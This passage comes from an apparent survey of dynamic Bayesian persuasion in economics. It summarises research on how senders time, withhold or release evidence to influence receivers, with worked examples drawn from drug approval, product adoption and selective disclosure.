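The results for renewal chains do not help either, because no shock ever redraws a Bayesian's posterior. Strong cases can therefore accumulate, as in the example with certain and doubtful cases. The results of Arieli and colleagues rely on structure that a general Markov chain lacks, since their posteriors lie on a line and the kernels that move them often preserve the Blackwell order.

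### When the discount factor makes no difference

Lehrer and Shaiderman (2026), in *Markovian persuasion*, study how patience affects the sender's payoff when the state changes and that payoff can depend on the receiver's belief in almost any way. They assume that the probability of each state approaches a long-run value that does not depend on the starting point. As δ approaches 1, the sender's average payoff per date approaches a limit that does not depend on the receiver's initial belief, because she can wait for that belief to drift to the long-run probabilities.

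This number is never above the best one-date payoff at the long-run belief. Lehrer and Shaiderman find exactly when the two are equal. Among the beliefs that the sender may induce in an optimal one-date policy, there must be a set in which each belief drifts, after one date, to an average of beliefs in the set. The sender can then split the drifted belief back into beliefs in the set and do the same at every later date, so her payoff from the long-run belief is the same at every discount factor.

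In the example with a switching probability of 0.1, the beliefs 0 and 0.72 drift to 0.1 and 0.676, which are still between 0 and 0.72, so the condition holds. It fails if quality switches with probability 0.9. A receiver who knows that quality is low today then assigns probability 0.9 to high quality tomorrow, which is above 0.72. He will invest without persuasion, and the sender gains nothing from his extra optimism.

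The two-state theorem of Renault and colleagues still applies to this chain, so the greedy policy is optimal. It gives the following average payoffs per date:

| Discount factor | Start at 1/2 | Start with quality known to be low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.694 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.651 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.593 | 0.593 |

Lehrer and Shaiderman remark that the literature contains no example in which a greedy policy is optimal although their condition fails. This chain appears to be such an example. They list two questions as open: when greedy policies are optimal in general, and what a patient sender should do when the condition fails.

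They also prove that only renewal chains satisfy the condition for every payoff. This fits Renault and colleagues' finding that the greedy policy is optimal in a renewal chain that starts from its long-run distribution.

In the table, patience lowers the payoff from one starting belief and raises it from another. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that the payoff from the long-run belief never rises with δ, in any chain. In the proof, the receiver forgets everything he has heard with a fixed probability at each date. If the starting belief is the long-run belief, each lapse restarts the problem, so frequent lapses have the same effect as a low discount factor. Extra lapses can only help the sender, because they let her use her information afresh.

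The effect of raising δ can differ for other starting beliefs. Suppose every state in the chain can eventually lead to every other and the receiver knows the initial state. Shaiderman reports from earlier work with Lehrer that the sender's payoff, averaged over initial states weighted by their long-run probabilities, never falls as δ rises.

A learning sender always gains from patience because, under any fixed policy, adoption at date t gives her δ^(t−1), which rises with δ. This is consistent with the result for long-run beliefs. The distribution of posteriors stays the same from date to date only if the sender has nothing more to learn, in which case she persuades at date 1 and her discount factor is irrelevant. While evidence is still arriving, the distribution is still changing, and a higher δ makes future evidence more valuable to her.

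## When evidence is public or cannot be stored

If receivers saw every result at the same time as the learning sender, she could neither save a strong result for later nor pool it with a weak one. In the two-signal sequence with a threshold of 0.72, date-1 receivers would adopt after a favourable first result, which has probability 0.5. Date-2 receivers would adopt only after two favourable results, which have probability 0.325. With a tenth of the receivers at date 1, she would get 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.343, compared with 0.593 when the evidence is private.

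The sender does better if she can cancel the second trial once the first has gone well. The receivers' belief then stays at 3/4, everyone adopts from date 1 onward, and her payoff is 0.5. Being able to stop research recovers more than half of the payoff she loses when evidence becomes public.

### Research that the persuader pays for

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies this power in drug approval. A company runs trials, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. The evidence is a *Brownian motion*, a running score that fluctuates continuously and drifts up if the drug is good and down if it is bad. Research costs the company a fixed amount per unit of time, and approval brings it a fixed benefit whatever the drug's quality. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one, so it has a threshold l like the receivers'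 in the adoption problem. The company and the regulator both discount the future.

Suppose the company may apply for approval only once. It continues research until the public belief either reaches l, when it applies immediately, or falls to some lower limit, when it abandons the drug. As in the one-date problem, the regulator is indifferent when it approves.

If research is free, the company never gives up. Let r be the discount rate and κ the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the gap between the two drifts divided by the size of the jitter. The company's payoff, as a share of the benefit from approval, is then

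(π/l) × (odds of π ÷ odds of l)^(α−1), where α = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/κ²).

The first factor is the ceiling on adoption, and the second is the loss from delay. With π = 1/2 and l = 0.72, the payoff is 0.694 without discounting, 0.637 if 2r/κ² is 0.1, and 0.270 if it is 2. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the company's payoff approaches the ceiling as research costs and discounting vanish. The company can achieve this without committing to a research plan, because at every belief it still wants to follow its original plan.

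A regulator that can turn the company down and wait for more results will not approve at l. It gains nothing from approving there and loses nothing by waiting, since the company pays for the extra evidence. The approval standard therefore rises above l. The company now needs stronger evidence to win approval, so it abandons doubtful drugs earlier. If the regulator can commit to a standard before research starts, it chooses a more lenient one to keep the company working on drugs that begin badly, and both sides gain.

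Henry and Ottaviani compare these arrangements with the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. A 1938 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards in advance. If research were free and nobody discounted the future, letting the regulator set standards in advance would be best for society, and leaving authority with the company would put too many bad drugs on the market. With high enough research costs or discounting, the ranking reverses. A regulator that ignores the company's costs and benefits demands so much evidence that too few drugs are approved.

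Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcomes would be the same if the company kept its results private, as long as it could prove what it had found and the regulator could see how long research had lasted. A regulator who knows that a trial ran for a year will treat a missing month of results as bad news. In Arieli and colleagues' model, the sender avoids this inference by committing in advance to stay silent.

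### A decision maker who can wait

In the approval problem, the regulator can act only when the company applies. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) let the decision maker choose when to act. In one of their examples, a regulator decides whether to recall a drug. News about the drug arrives publicly, and she can order an irreversible recall at any time. By waiting, she gives up the benefit of acting sooner. The manufacturer can run tests of any design but must disclose whatever it finds, so it can avoid disclosing bad news only by not learning it.

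If the manufacturer wants to delay the recall and can commit to future tests, its best strategy is to promise full disclosure at a later date. The regulator waits because the information will be useful to her. If the manufacturer cannot commit, she believes the promise only if the two sides disagree little about when a recall is justified. A manufacturer that would oppose a recall whatever the facts has no reason to keep the promise.

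Such a manufacturer releases information a little at a time, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". Suppose the regulator would order a recall if the probability that the drug is harmful rose above 0.6, and public news has just raised it to 0.7. The manufacturer runs a test that has a 3/4 chance of lowering her belief to 0.6, in which case she waits, and a 1/4 chance of proving harm, in which case she orders the recall. The manufacturer gains from the test, but the regulator is no better off on average than without it.

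A sender who wants early action, such as a product manager trying to hurry a launch, does worse. The executive deciding on the launch expects more information soon, so she waits. The manager then discloses sooner to end the waiting, which makes her expect information even sooner. In equilibrium he discloses everything immediately, and he may end up worse off than if he had nothing to disclose. If he could commit, then for some parameter values he would run one imprecise test at the start, chosen to maximise the chance of immediate action, and disclose nothing more. The adoption sender does the same when she persuades at date 1 and then stays silent, so she also relies on being able to stop disclosing.

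### Outside news and a deadline

A sender may control her own tests but not what others publish. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) models a buyer who can accept an offer, reject it or wait, and who must decide by a deadline. The seller can run any experiment at each date, outside signals arrive between dates, and everyone sees all the results. Both sides discount, and neither can commit to future choices.

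The buyer's threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because he has less left to learn by waiting. This gives the seller a reason to keep him uncertain and persuade him late. But while she waits, he sees the outside news, and a favourable signal may raise his belief well above the threshold. The excess is a surplus in the sense used for the learning sender, but she cannot use it to persuade him in doubtful cases.

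Suppose there are two dates and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Accepting is worth 2 to the buyer if the product is good and 0 if it is bad, while rejecting is worth 1, so at the deadline he accepts if his belief that it is good is at least 1/2. His prior is 0.4. Between the dates, an outside signal reveals a bad product with probability 0.5 and never misidentifies a good one. At date 1 he accepts only if his belief is at least 0.69, so the seller can persuade him immediately with probability at most 0.578. She gets a higher payoff, 0.622, by disclosing almost nothing at date 1. With probability 0.98, her test raises his belief to 0.407, the lowest at which he is willing to wait, and otherwise it shows that the product is bad. If he waits, he accepts at date 2 unless the outside signal shows that the product is bad.

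The seller gains from waiting only if the outside signal is moderately accurate. If it exposes a bad product with probability 0.3, the buyer has little reason to wait, and the seller gets 0.696 by persuading him at once. If the probability is 0.95, a favourable signal raises his belief from 0.4 to 0.93 and wastes most of the surplus, so the seller does not wait. Early persuasion also responds non-monotonically to later evidence in the two-signal example, although the sender sees that evidence privately.

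Bizzotto and colleagues prove that, with outside news of this kind, the seller delays only if both sides are patient, the accuracy is intermediate and the deadline is not too far off. If the outside signal can prove only that the product is good, she always persuades at the first date.

Better outside news can even help the seller. Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, study a model with three dates and outside signals that are never conclusive. The buyer may wait at date 1 partly because he expects the seller to supply information at date 2. More accurate news can lead her to supply less then, which removes this reason for waiting and makes him easier to persuade at date 1. If she could commit, she could promise to supply less without needing better outside news.

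### Evidence that comes slowly

The sellers and manufacturers above can produce a decisive test instantly. Escudé and Sinander (2023) drop this assumption in *Slow persuasion*. Their sender chooses at each moment how fast Brownian evidence arrives, up to a fixed limit, and everyone sees it. The decision maker acts continually on his current belief, as a sequence of short-lived receivers would, and the sender receives a discounted payoff as long as he does what she wants. She cannot hide evidence or make up for lost time later, but she can keep his belief from changing by producing no more evidence.

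A sender who only wants adoption should produce evidence at full speed until the belief reaches l and then stop. A tighter limit on speed delays adoption but does not change the total amount of evidence, unless she also cares about the truth. In Escudé and Sinander's example, the decision maker takes a risky action when the probability of a good state is at least 2/3, and the sender's payoff is then 3p − 1 at belief p. If she stops at 2/3, her payoff is 1 forever. More evidence could raise it to 2 but could also soon end the risky action.

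Solving their equation for the value of continuing gives a cutoff at κ² = 4.5r, where κ is the signal-to-noise ratio at full speed and r is the sender's discount rate. Above the cutoff she continues until the truth is known, and below it she stops at 2/3. Slow evidence makes the gamble unattractive because the loss may come soon, while most of the gain comes late. Escudé and Sinander prove that a tighter speed limit reduces the total information the sender provides, whatever the two sides' preferences.

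In *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering* (Aïd, Bonesini and colleagues, 2025), the receiver estimates a quantity instead of the probability that something is good. He is trying to control this quantity, such as his household's electricity use, but sees only noisy readings of it from a device whose precision the sender sets once, at the start. He combines each reading with his previous estimate, giving the reading more weight when the device is more precise. This procedure is the *Kalman–Bucy filter*. The sender has no further control over the readings, so she cannot store or time them.

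### Persuasion in real time

Urgun and Whitmeyer come closest to the learning sender's problem, because their sender sees the evidence privately as it arrives. She commits to a reporting rule, which may include noise, vague labels, silence or delayed releases. She gets 1 if the receiver adopts when she stops, minus a cost that depends on the date.

Their result that she can reveal everything and persuade only by choosing when to stop depends on several conditions:

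- Quality is either high or low, and the evidence is Brownian with a known signal-to-noise ratio.
- The sender knows nothing about quality beyond the evidence so far, and cannot see future evidence.
- The cost of delay never falls with time and is convex, so each further week costs at least as much as the one before.
- The receiver cannot act before she stops.
- The receiver's belief never moves further than open disclosure could have moved it by the same date.

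The proof does not use the threshold rule, so the result also holds for any other bounded payoff that depends on the receiver's final belief.

The first step is to find how long it takes to bring about a given set of final beliefs. With Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)), an open sender who starts at π and stops at a random final belief P needs an average time of

(2/κ²) × (E[Ψ(P)] − Ψ(π)).

The average time is the same for every open stopping rule that leads to those final beliefs, and adding noise cannot shorten it. Suppose κ = 1, the prior is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.72. A sender who gives up when the belief falls to 0.28 persuades with probability 0.5 and takes 0.83 units of time on average. If she gives up at 0.10, she persuades with probability 0.645 but takes 1.78 units. To reach the maximum probability of 0.694, she would have to never give up, and the average time would be infinite.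 If each unit of time reduces her payoff by 0.1, she does best to give up at about 0.13, and she persuades with probability 0.63. A sender who only discounts never gives up, because failing late is no worse for her than failing early.

With a convex cost, the spread of stopping times also matters. Stopping at date 0 or date 2 with equal probability costs at least as much as stopping at date 1 for certain. Among open rules that lead to the same final beliefs, the one with the least spread in stopping times assigns a cutoff date to each belief, and the sender stops as soon as the cutoff date for her current belief has passed. The mathematician David Root introduced rules of this kind in 1969.

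### The disclosure clock

Urgun and Whitmeyer use a *disclosure clock* to compare this open rule with a policy of noise, silence and delayed release. The clock relies on a second belief that follows the same random law as the belief of someone who sees all the evidence. The clock reading at date t, written Cₜ, is the time this second belief takes to reach the value of the receiver's belief at date t.

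| What the sender does | What happens to the clock |
|---|---|
| Reveals everything as it arrives | It keeps pace with the calendar |
| Adds noise throughout | It runs slower than the calendar |
| Says nothing | It stands still |
| Releases a stored record in full | It jumps forward, at most to the current date |
| Sends a pooled verdict quickly | It may run ahead of the calendar |

The last condition in the list, which Urgun and Whitmeyer call *clock domination*, requires Cₜ ≤ t at every date. A policy that meets it and stops at date τ has moved the receiver's belief no further than τ units of open disclosure would. Root's rule, applied to the fully open belief, produces the same final beliefs. Its stopping times have the same average as C_τ and are no more spread out. Since C_τ ≤ τ, the cost under the open rule is no higher when the cost function is convex.

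Withheld evidence can therefore be released later in this model. In the September 2026 version of the paper, Urgun and Whitmeyer construct the clock for a sender who keeps a record and publishes it in batches. If she publishes nothing until date 3 and then publishes everything, her clock stays at 0 until date 3 and then jumps to 3. She can do this but gains nothing from it. If her cost rises strictly with time and she sometimes stops while the clock is behind, she does strictly worse than an open sender.

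Storing evidence is more of a problem if the receiver can stop listening and act whenever he likes. Urgun and Whitmeyer extend their result to this case when waiting lowers his payoff by a fixed amount per unit of time. They then require that the clock never run faster than calendar time over any interval, so the sender may be silent but cannot catch up afterward. Under that restriction, every equilibrium has an open, faster version that is at least as good for both sides.

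### What the clock rules out

The sender may release old evidence, but she may not first combine it into a report stronger than open disclosure could have produced in the same time. Urgun and Whitmeyer give an example in which such a report would benefit her. The prior is 1/2, and the evidence is such that by date 1 the sender's belief is above 1/2 with probability 1/2 and averages 2/3 in those cases. The threshold is slightly below 2/3. If she discloses openly, her belief reaches 2/3 by date 1 with probability about 0.43. If she waits until date 1 and then reports only whether her belief is above 1/2, she persuades with probability 1/2.

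In the example, she transmits this verdict through a noisy signal that she can make as fast as she likes. As she speeds it up, the transmission time shrinks toward zero, but the receiver's belief still moves as far as it would over a much longer period of open disclosure. If delay doesn't reduce her payoff until shortly after date 1 but reduces it greatly from then on, she does better than any sender who discloses openly.

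Arieli and colleagues let their sender pool in this way, so their theorem on grids needs a bound on her patience. In the earlier example with six dates, an open belief that has taken at most six steps reaches l with probability at most 29/64. Pooling everything at date 6 raises this probability to 30/64 and so violates the clock condition. The extra 1/64 requires delaying every adoption to date 6, which only a very patient sender will accept. The bound on δ excludes such senders. Urgun and Whitmeyer exclude the policy instead, which lets them allow any convex cost, including one that amounts to a deadline.

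Urgun and Whitmeyer's sender starts from the same prior as the receiver, so she also lacks the reserve of near-certain cases that can make waiting worthwhile for a patient sender on a grid.

Their proof does not cover a sender who discounts. With a discount factor of 0.5 per date, adoption at date 0 or date 2 with equal probability is worth 0.625, while certain adoption at date 1 is worth 0.5. Such a sender likes the uncertain timing that noise and delay create, so the second half of the argument fails for her. Openness is still best if she starts uninformed and has no deadline. The convexity argument that proved this on a grid also works for Brownian evidence if V is the company's payoff formula below l, extended in a straight line above l. The result then requires neither a bound on her patience nor a restriction on pooling.

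## Patient receivers, missing commitment and verifiable evidence

Every receiver in the adoption model decides once and leaves. Arieli and colleagues argue that a single strategic, forward-looking receiver could replace the whole sequence, because the sender commits to disclosing nothing more once the receiver's belief reaches the threshold l, leaving the receiver no reason to wait.

This argument shows that the sender's policy still works on a patient receiver, but another policy might work better. Whether one does depends on whether the receiver can reverse adoption and whether the sender can see his choices. If adoption is irreversible, her policy remains optimal. Information is useless to him once he has adopted, so she cannot reward him for adopting by telling him more later, and he adopts only if his belief is at least l. Her policy also remains optimal if he chooses afresh at each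 date but she cannot see his choices. His choice today then has no effect on what he learns tomorrow, so he does what is best for him today.

If the receiver chooses afresh at each date and the sender can see his choices, she can reward adoption today with information tomorrow. Take the two-signal example with a threshold of 0.72, and suppose that date 1 has a tenth of the weight in both sides' payoffs and date 2 the rest. The best policy for short-lived receivers gives the sender a payoff of 0.593. Suppose she instead asks the receiver to adopt at date 1 without telling him anything, promises him a recommendation at date 2 based on both results, and threatens permanent silence if he refuses.

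The receiver's belief at date 1 is 1/2, which is 0.22 below the threshold, so adopting then lowers his weighted surplus by 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022. To compensate him, the sender must leave him a surplus of 0.022/0.9 = 0.024 at date 2. If she recommends adoption at posteriors of 12/13 and 4/7, the surplus is 0.040. She can therefore give up 0.016 of it by also recommending adoption in some cases at 3/7, which brings the probability of adoption at date 2 to 0.553. Her payoff is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.553 = 0.598. The best contract of this kind gives her 0.605. Under that contract, she raises his belief to 0.63 before asking him to adopt early, and she asks with probability 0.46.

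A patient receiver still refuses any arrangement that loses him money overall, so the sender's payoff cannot exceed the ceiling of π/l, or 0.694. But she now has to balance surplus and deficit only over the whole relationship, so she can use a surplus at date 2 to cover a deficit at date 1. A sender who knows the quality from the start reaches the ceiling at date 1, so she does not need rewards.

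### Information as a wage

Rewards matter even to a fully informed sender if the receiver has more than two actions. In *Contracting over Persistent Information*, Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2021) study a principal who wants an agent to do a certain task as often as possible. She commits to a disclosure policy before learning which of two states holds, and she can see what the agent does.

In their example, the agent can do the task, which pays him 1/2 in either state, or bet on one of the states. A correct bet on state 0 pays him 1 and a correct bet on state 1 pays him 2. He initially gives state 1 a probability of 1/3, and both sides have a discount factor of 1/2. At every belief, one of the bets pays him at least 2/3 on average, so a short-lived agent would never do the task. A patient one does it for several dates:

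| Date | Agent's belief in state 1 if he does the task | Probability that he does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/11 | 11/12 |
| 3 | 7/39 | 13/16 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 3/32 |
| 5 | | 0 |

The principal gets 0.84 of what she would get if the agent did the task forever. At date 1 the task gives him 1/6 less than his best bet. She compensates him by revealing state 1 at date 2 with probability 1/12, which raises his average payoff from then on by 1/6. She reveals no more than this because each piece of information can compensate him only once. He stops doing the task once he knows the state, so she wants to compensate him with the lowest possible probability of revealing it. She reveals state 1 because a correct bet on it gives him twice the payoff of a correct bet on state 0, so she would have to reveal state 0 with probability 1/6 to compensate him equally. When she does not reveal state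 1, he thinks it less likely, and his expected payoff from betting on state 0 rises. The task then gives him even less relative to his best bet (5/22 less at date 2), and she has to reveal more at the next date.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the principal either stops disclosing information once the agent would choose the task anyway or continues until the agent knows the state. The more patient the agent is, the later he learns it.

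When the state is fixed, the sender has no information left to offer as a reward once the receiver knows the truth. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) lets the state keep changing. The sender also commits to her policy, and her best policy is to report the state with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually vanishes. She can still influence a receiver who knows the current state by threatening to conceal how it changes next.

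### Why the sender would break her policy

All of these policies rely on commitment. In the two-signal example with δ = 0.9 and short-lived receivers, the best policy requires the sender to stay silent at date 1 in 38 percent of the cases in which her first result is favourable. Silence is then worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 to her, because she will recommend adoption at date 2 only if the second result is also favourable. If she instead recommended adoption at date 1, trusting receivers would adopt at once and she would get 1. She would gain even more by deviating after an unfavourable first result, when silence is worth only 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315.

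Commitment matters because the sender has to hold back good cases for later and give up on bad ones. If receivers expected her to give in to the temptation to do otherwise, they would ignore her recommendations. She has no such temptation after making a recommendation, when the policy only requires her to say nothing more.

### Reputation

A sender who faces a long series of receivers may keep her word to protect her reputation. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a long-lived sender without commitment whose messages receivers cannot check when they act. They find that even a very patient sender matches the average payoff from commitment only if later receivers observe perfectly how accurate her messages were and the best policy under commitment sorts states into messages without randomising.

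The product example fails the second condition, because the sender recommends bad products with probability 7/18. When a recommended product turns out to be bad, receivers cannot tell whether she followed her policy or cheated. To keep her to the policy, they have to distrust her for a while after some failures, including innocent ones, which lowers her payoff. *Persuasion for the long run*, the version published in 2024, shows that if the public record contains only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do, the sender can get the full commitment payoff without these periods of distrust.

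Reputation probably works less well for a sender who is still learning. Receivers may eventually find out that a product was bad, but not that she was only 25 percent sure it was good when she recommended it. A government promoting a single vaccine also has no series of past recommendations for people to judge.

### Receivers who can walk away

In *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) ask whether the receiver's option to stop listening can discipline the sender. The sender gradually produces public evidence and chooses what kind to produce. Both sides lose some utility for every moment she spends on it. She cannot commit to future experiments, and the receiver can act at any time.

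Persuasion can fail completely because a receiver who expects little information decides at once. When he is about to leave, the sender seeks evidence that might persuade him immediately. That evidence is too uninformative to be worth waiting for, so he is right to expect little. In other equilibria, the receiver expects the sender to continue. If she pauses, he waits for her to resume, so she gains nothing by pausing. As the cost of listening approaches zero, the sender's payoff in these equilibria can come close to her payoff under commitment, her payoff under full disclosure, or anything in between.

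The receiver must gain enough to cover his costs, so the sender cannot leave him indifferent as she would under commitment. In the product example with a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 0.72, suppose listening costs him 0.02 in total. The surplus from adoption must then be at least 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056, so the probability of adoption is at most (0.5 − 0.0056)/0.72 = 0.687, compared with 0.694 under commitment.

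When the receiver's belief is close to the threshold, the sender looks for conclusive proof that the product is bad. She usually finds none, and his belief drifts up. When he is so pessimistic that this would take too long, she looks for strong good news instead. She rarely finds it, and his belief drifts down while she searches.

### Promises that keep themselves

In Koh and colleagues' model, an agent sees the result of every experiment and decides when to stop and act. If he is indifferent between stopping and continuing at every moment, the principal will carry out her plan, so she loses nothing by being unable to commit to her future experiments. This result comes from their earlier paper, *Attention capture*.

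For example, suppose an agent must guess which of two states holds. He earns 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 per unit of time before he answers, and believes state R has probability 0.4. The principal wants him to wait until date 0.2, when she will run a test that moves this probability to either 0 or 2/3. His expected payoff is 0.6 whether he answers now or waits for the test, so he is willing to wait.

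If the principal says nothing in the meantime, then at date 0.1 he expects 0.5 from answering and 0.6 from waiting, so she could postpone the test a little and he would still stay. To remove this temptation, she releases partial evidence that moves his belief to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability by date 0.1. At a belief of 0.2 he expects 0.7 from either choice, and at 0.6 he expects 0.5 from either, so any postponement would make him leave.

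If both sides' payoffs are convex in time, as in the paper's example with exponential discounting, the principal can keep the agent indifferent just by telling the agent to continue or stop. If both are concave, the principal needs to provide interim news like that in the example.

The adoption sender cannot use this device with short-lived receivers, because they gain nothing from future information and so cannot punish her by leaving if she withholds it. Koh and colleagues extend their solution method to a principal who learns gradually, but not their result about commitment.

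### Choosing which results to show

In the models above, the receiver either sees every experiment or can verify nothing when he acts, but companies often run trials privately and publish some of them. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who commits neither to which experiments she runs nor to what she reveals. She designs the experiments herself, and the number she can run is random and known only to her. She can hide any result but cannot forge one.

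In their example, the prior is 1/2, the receiver adopts if he believes the product is good with probability at least 3/4, and commitment would give the sender a payoff of 2/3. Suppose that after each experiment she can run another with probability 1/2. She repeats a test that is always positive for a good product and is positive for a bad product with probability 0.2. If she gets any positive results, she publishes exactly one.

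If the sender could test only once, a positive result would imply a belief of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. But the receiver knows that she may have tested several times. A bad product gets at least one positive result with probability 1/3, so his belief is 0.5/(0.5 + 1/6) = 3/4 and he adopts. The sender uses a more demanding test than she would under commitment, but because the receiver allows for repeated testing, the probability of adoption is the same, 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

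The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has an action that punishes unexpected disclosures. Such an action always exists when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state. The first requirement cannot be relaxed in the adoption problem. If the sender might have been unable to run any experiments, she could stay silent after bad results and pass for a sender with no results. Receivers would then have to decline after silence, and would therefore reject some good products for which she had no evidence. Under the commitment policy she recommends every good product, so even a small probability of having no evidence prevents her from achieving the full commitment payoff. This applies to a company whose first trial may not yet have finished.

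Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a less favourable conclusion. Their sender commits only to an initial experiment, whose design and result everyone sees. She may then run more experiments privately and publish whichever results she likes. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but run others after approval. They cite a finding that only 40.9 percent of 4,209 trials required to report to the FDA did so within the one-year deadline.

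In their main example, the sender's payoff equals the receiver's action. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. With a prior of 1/4, the best experiment under commitment leads to a belief of 1/3 with probability 3/4 and a belief of 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1.5. But at a belief of 1/3, the sender would like to run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if it proves the state good, which would raise the receiver's action from 2 to 3. A receiver who suspects this treats the absence of proof as bad news, so his belief falls below 1/3 and he chooses 0.

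Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the sender could not gain by revealing any state that the receiver still thinks possible. They assume that higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver, and that the sender prefers higher actions. If the best experiment leads only to credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff, whatever the receiver thinks about how many tests she can run. If it leads to a belief that is not credible, then for some distributions of that number she gets strictly less in every equilibrium. This result requires the receiver to be uncertain about the number, because if he knew that she could run exactly five more tests, she could run five uninformative ones and publish them all to prove that she had hidden nothing.

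Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. In the main model of Arieli and Stewart, he may believe anything, even that the state is bad after seeing proof that it is good. This lets him punish the private test in the example above. Dai and colleagues require him to accept proof. Arieli and Stewart add this requirement in an extension and find that their result still holds under a further condition. When the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, that condition is equivalent to credibility.

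The two papers agree in the adoption problem. The best one-date policy leads to beliefs of 0 and l. The sender already has what she wants at l, and she has nothing favourable to prove at 0. Both papers concern a single decision, though, so neither shows that an impatient sender would hold back a favourable result.

### Publishing or withholding a result

In the adoption model, the sender can give the same recommendation at a posterior of 3/4 and at one of 1/4. If she can only publish a result or withhold it, but can commit to a rule for doing so, the restriction does not lower her payoff at a single date. With a first result of accuracy 3/4 and a threshold of 0.72, she commits to publishing an unfavourable result with probability 44/47 and withholding every favourable one. When she publishes nothing, the receivers' belief is exactly 0.72 and they adopt. The overall probability of adoption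 is 25/47, as before.

With two dates, she would need silence both to bring about adoption now and to hold cases back for later. Her best policy in the two-signal example with δ = 0.9 is to publish a favourable first result with probability 20/33. If she publishes nothing at the first date, she publishes the second result whenever it is favourable, without revealing the first. Adoption begins with probability 10/33 at each date, and her payoff is 19/33, or 0.576, compared with 0.593 when she can word her recommendations freely.

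Without commitment, the sender would publish a favourable first result immediately, since adoption at date 1 is worth 1 to her and adoption at date 2 at most 0.9. Silence at date 1 would then reveal an unfavourable result, after which even a favourable second result could not persuade anyone. She gets 0.5 in an equilibrium where date-2 receivers keep adopting if she says nothing about the second result. In another equilibrium they take her silence about it as bad news, and she gets 0.343, the same as if all evidence were public.

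### Evidence that adopters generate

In Knoepfle and Salmi's *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (2024), a designer who wants what is best for the adopters commits to a public rule for when to release each kind of evidence. She can delay evidence but not fake it. The evidence comes from the adopters themselves, an effect that Arieli and colleagues leave out of the vaccination case. Each person adopts at most once and would do so immediately if no information were coming. Because information is coming, they prefer to let others go first.

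Suppose adopting a good product is worth 1 and adopting a bad one −18/7, so that adopting is worthwhile if the product is good with probability at least 0.72. At a prior of 0.9, adopting is worth 0.643 on average. A person with a discount rate of 0.1 therefore loses 0.064 per unit of time by waiting. He gains from waiting only if evidence exposes a bad product in the meantime. If evidence would expose a bad product at rate h, the expected gain per unit of time is 0.1 × h × 18/7, where 0.1 is the probability that the product is bad. This equals the loss when h = 0.25. When all evidence is public, people therefore adopt just fast enough to produce evidence at that rate. If they adopted faster, everyone would rather wait.

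The designer speeds this up by withholding good news. Under full disclosure, if good and bad products reveal themselves equally often, the absence of news leaves belief at 0.9 and h at 0.25. When only bad news is public, its absence raises belief. By the time a bad product would have been exposed with probability 0.63, belief has reached 0.961, receivers lose more by waiting, and h is 0.85.

Knoepfle and Salmi prove that an optimal policy for the designer is to release bad news immediately and hold good news until a fixed date. Bad news stops people from adopting by mistake, while good news only leads them to adopt sooner when they were already willing to adopt. More patient people care more about avoiding mistakes than about adopting early, so they gain from getting bad news sooner and good news later, and the least patient are no worse off. The policy resembles the rules for some clinical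 trials, in which researchers must report serious harm at once but publish evidence of benefit at the end.

Unlike the designer, a sender who wants adoption whatever the quality does not want to disclose bad news, since it can only reduce adoption. Both delay good news, but the sender does so to combine it with later results, while the designer does so to keep people from waiting for it.

### Evidence with and without a date

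Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study a sender who has no commitment power and whose evidence can go out of date. The state switches at random from good to bad at rate λ₁ and from bad to good at rate λ₀. At a random date, the sender privately obtains one piece of evidence that proves the state at that moment. She can publish it at any later time or never. Her payoff at each moment is the receiver's belief that the state is good, and she discounts at rate r.

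If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender publishes good evidence immediately, because delay cannot make it look more recent. She holds back bad evidence at first. The receiver grows more pessimistic while she is silent, since she would have published good evidence. Meanwhile, the bad evidence becomes less informative about the current state as it ages, so publishing it would lead to a less pessimistic belief. She publishes it when silence and publication would lead to the same belief. If both switching rates are 1, the prior is 1/2 and evidence arrives at rate 0.5, she waits about 1.16 units of time, and the receiver's belief is then 0.45 whether or not she publishes. The delay does not depend on r, because at every moment she does what gives the higher belief.

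Without dates, her patience matters. Suppose she obtains good evidence at the start, when the receiver's belief is p₀, and he expects her to publish it at once. If she waits for a short time ε, she loses about (1 − p₀)ε because his belief stays at p₀ instead of rising to 1. But he then takes the evidence for fresh, which raises his later beliefs by an amount worth about λ₁ε/(λ₀ + λ₁ + r). Waiting is better if

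p₀ > (λ₀ + r)/(λ₀ + λ₁ + r).

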